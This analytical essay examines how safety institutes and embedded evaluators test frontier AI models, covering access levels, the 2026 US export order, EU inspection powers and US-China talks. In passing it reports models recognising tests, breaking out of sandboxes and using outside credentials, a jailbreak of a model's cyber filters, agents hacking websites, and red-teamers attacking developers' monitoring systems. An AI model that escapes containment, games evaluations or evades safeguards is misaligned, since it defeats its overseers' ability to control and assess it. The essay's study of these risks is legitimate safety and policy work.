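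Hiding everything also makes a test less informative. Suppose the enclave reports that a model solved 12 of 50 hacking tasks. The testers can't tell whether it failed the other 38 because it lacked the skill, it refused or their software crashed. To find out, they would have to release some transcripts, and each one reveals part of the test to the developer and part of the model's behaviour to the institute. An enclave is therefore best for repeating a well-understood test on a new model. AISI could not have learned from scores alone that GPT-6 Astra had recognised some messages as automated.

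### Proving which model gave the answer

An enclave can confirm which program ran, but the institute can't confirm this when it tests a model through an ordinary interface. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

The developer begins by publishing a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights *W* and a secret random number *r*:

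*c* = *H*(*W*, *r*).

Nobody can work backwards from the code *c* to the weights, and the developer can't find a different model that gives the same code. The institute then sends a question, *x*, and the developer returns the answer, *y*, with a proof that it knows a *W* and an *r* that produce *c*, and that the model with weights *W* answers *x* with *y*. The institute can check the proof without seeing *W*.

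This prevents the developer from using one model for an easy question and another for a hard one. A regulator could later demand a proof that the released model has the same commitment as the one the institute tested. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the institute also has to fix the random numbers in advance. Otherwise the developer could rerun the model until it gave a harmless answer and truthfully prove that the model had produced it.

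Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed just under 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion weights. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need about 19 hours. Proving a single answer from each of the 999 runs in AISI's Astra comparison would then take more than two years on one such machine, and real runs contain many answers. The developer could use many machines, or prove only a random sample of answers, which would still catch widespread cheating. If the developer used another model for 10% of the answers, a sample of 30 would expose the substitution about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.96).

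The proof protects the weights but not the model's answers, which the institute can store and someone could steal to distill the model. It doesn't hide the institute's questions from the developer either. It also doesn't show whether the model is safe or whether the test was any good. It is most useful when the two sides distrust each other, so a Chinese institute testing an American model would have more use for it than a British one would.

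### Evaluators who work inside the company

The methods described so far limit contact between people, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed increasing it. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and study both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" that a company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

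Embedded evaluators can help check claims about training that can't be verified by testing the finished model. If a company says it never trains a model on the reasoning the model writes, for example, an evaluator with access to the training code has a good chance of finding out whether that is true. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside large banks, although those supervisors have legal authority and the evaluators come by invitation. In late November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be one of five parts of a law on frontier AI.

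Anthropic announced its most extensive arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can insist on redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

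Under Anthropic's three-tier scheme, evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic says it may let SecureBio move up, and a foreign institute might reasonably start in the lowest tier and move up the same way.

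Several of these rules are meant to limit what evaluators can take away in memory. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The embedded team also works apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see its work. This separation means only six people could carry secrets out, but it doesn't limit what those six know.

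Anthropic and OpenAI worried during the negotiations that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company staff observe evaluators and barring anyone embedded in one laboratory from working in another at the same time. An observer can stop an evaluator from copying a file but not from understanding what it contains, and might also make employees less willing to speak frankly. The ban only delays the problem, since an evaluator can join a rival the following month.

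A waiting period would help more. If the lead is about six months, most of what an evaluator learned at one developer would be out of date by the time a six-month wait allowed them to work with another, though an unusual idea that nobody else had found could still be valuable. The wait would also reduce the time that evaluators spend in frontier laboratories, and few people are qualified to do this work. An evaluator who spent four months inside a company and then waited six would be working in a frontier laboratory only 40% of the time.

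### How close the access really is

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the internals of models during training. These details come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi that quotes the announcements at length.

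In some respects these agreements go beyond AL3. Four months is about four times the code's 20 business days, and OpenAI says evaluators can receive source code and training data if they need them for their work. Goodfire's project may also be one of the first in which outsiders study the internals of a closed frontier model. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi considers it closer to contract work than an independent assessment.

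In other respects, the evaluators have less access than an employee. They can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

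These publication rules protect secrets from readers but not from the evaluators. They can also weaken the evaluators' warning, because a trade secret may also be the best evidence of a risk. After the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that no other edits had removed anything important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that, when deciding what to write and redact, they had considered whether a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in future. Foreign institutes that depend on developers' goodwill would face the same pressure.

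Financial ties can also make an evaluator less independent. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. A government institute would at least have its own budget, so the laboratory would not need to pay it.

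There is some evidence that a short period of inside access can be productive. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar success at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood also worked for three weeks. These exercises tested the companies' monitoring rather than a model's abilities, so they are only partial evidence of what an institute could learn from a model in that time. They also gave outsiders detailed knowledge of how to get past two developers' defences.

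Thieves might target evaluators instead of developers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Giving embedded evaluators computers from the developer reduces this risk, because sensitive files stay on machines the developer protects.

### Could an embedded evaluator be a foreign national?

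Foreign organisations already do some of this work. Apollo was based in the United Kingdom when Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described it in December 2024, and Faculty began as a London company. But an organisation's location is a poor guide to the nationality of its inspectors. A British organisation can send American staff, and an American nonprofit can employ British or Chinese researchers. The restrictions Anthropic announced for METR concern kinds of information, not researchers' nationalities.

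Under the US rule on deemed exports, whether a developer needs a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign evaluator in the United States depends on the evaluator's home country. The developer generally needs one only if it would need a licence to send the same technology to that country, so a Chinese evaluator in San Francisco could require a licence for something that a British colleague could see without one. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents or to technology that isn't controlled. However, an embedded evaluator may see a mixture of code, data and test results, and the company's lawyers would then have to sort it into controlled and uncontrolled material before the evaluator arrived.

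An evaluator with a licence might still lose access. In 2026, the US government temporarily banned the release of Anthropic's latest models to any foreign national, with no exception for allies. A similar order could presumably end a foreign evaluator's work halfway through, so an institute would be wise to include some American citizens in its team or agree in advance on what happens to unfinished tests.

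An inspector who works for a foreign government, unlike one from a foreign nonprofit, may have a duty to report findings to that government. Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no financial or operational ties to the company, but an AISI official could meet that condition and still answer to the British government. Suppose the official learns that an unreleased model can break into a type of server that British hospitals use. A confidentiality agreement might forbid telling the government, while the official's job would seem to require it. The developer and both governments should agree on how to handle such cases before the visit. They might decide, for instance, that an official can immediately report an urgent danger but not the training method behind it.

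Embedding staff from a rival state's institute is hard to imagine at present. Every rule about what embedded staff remember depends on being able to punish someone who breaks it, and a company could hardly enforce a waiting period against a Chinese official who had gone home. China's rules also don't provide for an equivalent place in return. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but independent outsiders have no right to a continuing role inside a laboratory during development, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. For rivals, an enclave that releases a few agreed scores looks more realistic because it doesn't require the two sides' staff to talk to each other.

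### A decision with invented numbers

A developer choosing between these options has to weigh the chance of finding a flaw against the chance of a leak. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the choice could work.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious flaw that the developer has missed, and that the flaw would cost 1,000 units if nobody found it before release. A foreign institute's tests raise the chance of finding it by 20 percentage points at AL1, 35 at AL2 and 45 at AL3. Each level also carries some chance of a leak. The net value of testing is

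(chance of flaw × cost of flaw × added chance of finding it) − (chance of leak × loss from leak).

At AL1, for example, the benefit is 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.20, or 20 units.

| Access | Expected benefit | Chance of leak | Loss if it leaks | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | 20 | 1% | 200 | 2 | 18 |
| AL2 | 35 | 3% | 400 | 12 | 23 |
| AL3 | 45 | 5% | 800 | 40 | 5 |

AL2 comes out best. Testers find the most at AL3, but the last 10 units of benefit bring 28 units of extra cost.

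If the institute does its AL3 work on the developer's premises, and this cuts the chance of a leak from 5% to 1%, the expected cost falls to 8 and the net value rises to 37, making AL3 the best choice. Even if the restrictions made the testers somewhat less effective, AL3 would remain better than AL2 as long as the testers still added more than 31 percentage points of detection.

The partner's own progress can have a similar effect. A close follower would gain less from a leak, so the developer could show it more. If the partner is so close behind that a leak would do only a quarter as much harm, AL3 is worth 35 without any on-site testing, compared with 32 for AL2 and 19.5 for AL1. This may seem odd to a government that worries most about its closest rival, and it would no longer hold if a small leak could decide who wins, because a leak to a close follower would then do more harm.

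The choice also depends on how likely the developer thinks a serious flaw is before testing. With the original leak figures, AL1 is best if that chance is below about 7%, AL2 between 7% and 28%, and AL3 above that. A developer could therefore start at AL1 and offer more access if early tests raised concerns, much as the nuclear testing treaty allowed closer inspection of larger explosions.

Nobody has measured these inputs for a real frontier model. The auditing experiments offer a little evidence about detection, but they used planted flaws and models well behind the frontier. In some of them, auditors did worse with tools that used the model's internals, so the increase from 35 to 45 points could be far too high, especially for a three-week visit. If auditors detected no more with AL3 than with AL2, there would be no reason to offer AL3. AISI and others have measured lead times, which help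 in estimating the loss from a leak, but converting four to seven months into a number of units is still guesswork.

The 10% chance of a flaw, the resulting loss of 1,000 units, the chances of a leak and the benefit of working on site are all guesses. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by evaluators unlikely but give no probability. The probability matters a great deal here because AL3 beats AL2 whenever its chance of a leak is below 2.75%. It will take many visits to tell whether the chance is that low. Fifty visits would produce one leak on average if the true chance were 2%, and two if it were 4%, so even a complete record of leaks could easily point to the wrong level.

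## What happened when the United States restricted foreign access in 2026

Developers don't always choose the level of access. The US government intervened twice in 2026. In June it issued an export order to Anthropic, and in September it asked for models to be withheld from AISI. Neither was a response to a leak through a safety institute.

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 have similar names, and news reports sometimes confuse them. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April. Mythos 5 came later and was one of the two models in the June order.

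| Model | Release in 2026 | First users | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Selected companies | Early access |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | General public | Tested its safeguards before release |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | A small group of partners | Was testing it in July |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | US organisations only | None before release |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Vetted organisations | Tested the underlying model before release |

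### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong filters against dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 has fewer because its users defend computer systems and need its hacking skills.

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company now needed a licence to export either model to any country "or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

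Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic shut them down for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address doesn't show citizenship, and many people used Fable 5 through software that other companies had built on it. A Canadian at a Texas company, for example, might have used it through an internal tool without Anthropic knowing. This indirect use could also count as an export, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

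### How a conversation became an export

Export controls require companies to get permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes lists of controlled items. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose. BIS can also privately notify one company that a particular export now needs a licence, in what is known as an "is informed" letter. Lutnick's order was such a letter. According to Greenberg Traurig, it was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

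If a French engineer in California reads controlled source code, the deemed-export rule treats this as an export to France. The rule uses the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

The rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that ordinary use of a model qualifies, since customers send and receive text without seeing the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it had also concluded that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS didn't already have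 it.

The government could reply that people can obtain the technology from a model's answers through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can do that with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The comparison is somewhat weaker if distillation is cheap, as the campaigns that Anthropic described in February suggest it can be.

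The legal case for control is stronger when a foreigner has the weights. According to the same essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, so Anthropic's foreign engineers were in a different position from its foreign customers. A foreign safety institute would be in a position like the customers' if it did only black-box testing, and like the engineers' if it held the weights. Access to log-probabilities or activations falls somewhere between the two, and I don't think anyone can say with confidence how a court would treat it.

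The legal basis for the controls was doubtful, but this protected nobody on the night of 12 June because Anthropic complied within hours. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Why the government acted

In his letter, Lutnick said the reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The two explanations are compatible, because if the filters failed completely, anyone with a Fable 5 account, including a foreign spy, would have something close to Mythos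 5. Some reports said that officials feared a particular group linked to China, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this rests on anonymous sources.

Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

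If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison in its own defence, and the government has not published its evidence. Finding easy vulnerabilities also doesn't show how the jailbreak would work on difficult ones. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

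The order fit neither explanation well. One of the regulations Lutnick relied on concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but he applied it to Britons and Canadians too. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, an American criminal could have gone on using the jailbreak. A Chinese agency could hide behind an American account as easily as a British one, which weakens one argument the government might make for restricting Britons.

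### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to DW. Fable 5 remained blocked, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would use it. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

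He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. At first, only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic worked with the government on extending access to foreign partners.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the case for the original order looks weaker.

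In return for the end of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and help develop standards for future models. It also promised American agencies expanded early access to important new models, technical staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for their research. It made no such promises to foreign institutes in that announcement.

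The controls lasted 18 days. If they had begun on the first day of a foreign institute's three weeks of access to one of these models, the institute would have had three days to use it.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to "a set of U.S. organizations". ITPro reported that this was the first time AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Parliament that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Both accounts may be accurate, since AISI could have known that Anthropic was excluding all foreign organisations without knowing why.

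The dispute widened later that month, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Because this was a request and not an export order, AISI's access now depended on whether the two companies chose to comply.

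The request may not be why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, although Politico took this as a sign that Anthropic was complying. Anthropic had withheld the model from every foreign organisation and said it was working with the government to widen access. The restriction could equally have been left over from the arrangements that followed the June order.

The government's stated reason had changed too. In June it was worried about foreign military intelligence, whereas in September it wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior official also told Politico that the developers were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with Fable 5, whose safeguards both the US government and AISI tested in the weeks before its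 release, unless the Americans tested them first.

How much delay this reason can justify depends on how quickly defenders fix the weaknesses a model finds. The British government says its monitoring service has cut the time it takes to fix a weakness from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. If American agencies needed eight days, AISI might still have time to test a model before its release, but if they needed 50, many models would already be on sale. AISI could then buy access like any other customer, and the request would mainly deny it access that customers don't get, such as to a version with the safeguards switched off.

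### The reversal in October

According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland.

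He didn't name all the models, and ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It is also unclear whether American agencies still go first, or whether Britain offered anything in return. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

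Later releases suggest that access returned. AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and OpenAI said the institute had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI and Anthropic also kept working together on older problems. On 23 October, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, both published analyses of the July test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project.

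Some of Anthropic's later results give an idea of what AISI missed. The company ran several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.1, the one model that AISI could not test before release, was less likely to break out than its predecessor but almost seven times as likely as its successor.

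This doesn't prove that AISI would have found anything Anthropic didn't know. The improvement in Mythos 5.2 may also be smaller than it looks, because the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect that it was being tested. An outside team could have helped check how much of the improvement was real, but only by studying both versions.

### The government's case and its critics

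The June order had some basis. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who doubt its legality, accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services. A government also has little time to deliberate when it hears that the safeguards may have failed on such a model and the public is already using it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). That may settle whether the procedure was lawful, but consulting CAISI for a day might have shown whether older models could do the same things.

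Critics also objected to how the order, which was meant to keep a hacking tool from enemies, affected allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration had been relaxing controls on chips for China while it cut off friendly governments. Some of those governments were using Mythos defensively, to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

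Hendrix also points out that the order was inconsistent with a memorandum the administration had issued a week earlier, which stated that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The order made Anthropic do much the same to allied governments. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

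Anthropic also received some of the blame. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said that Anthropic's chief executive had brought the order on himself by frightening people about AI. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Critics also called the September request protectionist, and the official's remark that the developers were American companies made this easy to believe. But protectionism usually means shielding domestic companies from foreign competitors. AISI doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, and Britain has no major AI developer to hold back. The charge fits the case of Mythos 5.1 better, because American security companies could use a new tool for finding vulnerabilities while their foreign competitors could not. That advantage might have been accidental, but an ally would have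 had trouble knowing whether it was.

I find the government's September reason more convincing than its other one. It justifies a delay that ends when the repairs are done, and a partner can plan around a delay if it knows how long it will last. Britain apparently wasn't told in September how long the delay would last.

### What Europe can demand

AISI had no legal right to access any of these models. The European Commission has had such a right since 2 August 2026, when its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect.

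The Commission can first demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to evaluate the model. It can also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can use its own staff for the evaluation or appoint outside experts.

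The Commission can require access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or activations, so a developer could dispute whether it has to give access to them. A request must explain its purpose and legal basis and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

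The Act protects secrets mainly through duties on the people who see them. Officials and outside experts must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may ask only for strictly necessary data, and they must protect it against intruders and delete it once they no longer need it. The Act doesn't require testers to work on the developer's premises or in a secure enclave.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 on a frontier model yet. The Commission would normally begin by asking questions and requesting documents, so it would not be surprising if there were no formal evaluations in the first few months. Even if the Commission never formally uses the power, developers who know it can demand access may have more reason to offer some voluntarily.

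The power might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, however, because the Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, and Anthropic had offered this one only to American organisations. The June order would have caused a worse problem, because European officials are foreign persons under American law. Giving them access without a licence would have broken the order, while refusing a valid request from the Commission could have led to a fine. Wilful violations of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so an American executive would almost certainly obey the order and perhaps withdraw the model from Europe. A legal right to inspect is therefore much less useful when the developer's own government forbids access than when the developer is reluctant to give it.

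### What one episode can show about voluntary access

In 2026 a request was apparently enough to interrupt AISI's voluntary access, without a new law or a formal order. An institute that plans its work around one country's developers should expect this to happen again. It may want to agree in advance with that country's government on who tests first and how long the other must wait.

Narayan's lobbying may have changed the policy and restored access. But the White House had asked for a delay only until American agencies finished their own tests, so access to the September models might have returned at about the same time without any lobbying. Neither government has said when those tests ended, so people outside the two governments can't easily tell which explanation is right.

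The episode also can't show whether a British law would have worked better. A formal request from the Commission for one of the same models in September could have shown whether the developer treated a legal demand differently from AISI's voluntary arrangement. Without that comparison, the best evidence will come from future releases. CAISI and AISI could each publish the date on which they received every new model. The dates would reveal nothing about how the models work, but after a few releases they would show how long Britain usually waits and whether the wait is growing.

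## What the United States and China have shared so far

Britain and the United States disagreed in 2026 over who should test a new model first, while the United States and China have no public arrangement for testing each other's unreleased models. The American and Chinese governments have mostly exchanged views, and they stopped even that for about two years after their first official meeting on AI.

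### The official record

| Occasion | Public result | Information either side has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | One day of talks, no joint statement | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi discuss new AI talks | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Perhaps warnings of incidents, but with no published definition of one |
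| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken promises about human control and "joint guardrails" | None made public |

At the meeting in Geneva, American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. Each side could choose what to mention, so they shared more complaints than facts.

The nuclear statement was more specific, but neither side can check whether the other is complying. An inspector would have to examine the systems that control a country's nuclear weapons, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, verification would require far more access than either state would tolerate. The two presidents could agree anyway, presumably because neither wanted software to start a nuclear war and so neither had to give anything up.

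Accounts differ slightly on what the United States and China agreed about AI talks at their May 2026 summit. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to a new round of talks but announced few details, while The Straits Times reported that they had discussed the idea without formalising it. The first dialogue took place in New York in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met for trade talks.

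Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments published short texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The governments agreed to exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange by or in November, and to set up a communication channel for incidents. Neither quoted passage specifies what a government must report, how quickly, or what happens if it fails to report.

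### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). That would have gone well beyond an exchange of views, because test methods contain practical know-how.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military actions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*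 noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

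One side's description of these meetings does not establish what both sides agreed to. In September the White House said the leaders had decided to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text of the same agreement still used the term "AI". The promise about military AI matters much more, but it has a similar weakness.

The dialogue between officials was apparently a separate event. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave its date as 27 November and said both sides had confirmed it. There appears to be no public report that it took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result. Officials may have exchanged test methods in private, but the only publicly known part of the exchange promised for November is a conversation between the two presidents, and a safety institute could do very little with its results.

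### What an alarm would have to contain

The incident channel could eventually provide more useful information than the dialogue. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if agents entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

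Suppose an American developer's AI agents break into a Chinese power company's network. The American government could send China several kinds of information about it, each with its own drawback.

| What the message contains | What China could do with it | What the United States gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The time, the affected computers and whether the agents have stopped | Check for damage and limit it | A developer lost control of its agents |
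| How the agents got in | Fix the weakness | A weakness that American networks may share |
| Logs of the agents' instructions and actions | Judge whether anyone ordered the attack | How the developer sets up and directs its agents |

The first kind of message costs little but may not be very convincing. Say Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. They expect a government that had an accident to report it every time, and a government that ordered an attack to claim it was an accident 80% of the time. After receiving the message, they should put the chance of a deliberate attack at

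(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

That is hardly lower than before. If the message came with logs that an attacker could convincingly fake only 10% of the time, the figure would fall to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but real officials would face the same difficulty, since a developer would be least willing to send the evidence most likely to calm a rival.

Agreeing on the format in advance would help. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests naming the responsible departments, deciding which incidents require notification and having officials meet regularly with technical experts, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Those experts could agree on a short log format that shows who instructed the agents and leaves out the software around them. They would also have to decide whether a stolen model or a market crash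 counts as an incident. If the definition is too narrow, the channel may go unused when it is needed, but a very broad one would require companies to reveal every embarrassing failure.

Older communication lines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two governments could easily set up a notification system but doubts they would use it effectively. He also points out that the plan leaves out the private sector. This is a serious gap because the developer has the logs and may be the first to know what happened, and a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received from its own companies.

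### What each side hopes for and fears

Some former American officials value the talks mainly as a source of information about China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that talking gives Washington "visibility" into China's plans, successes and failures. She added that a country that shuts itself out can't understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

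Hecker's experience supports the first part of her argument, since American scientists learned a lot about China's weapons programme by visiting it. The second part could make the talks less productive, because a Chinese official who reads that Washington hopes to exploit what it hears has good reason to say less. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the prospect of being exploited in this way reduces how much access two rivals can agree on.

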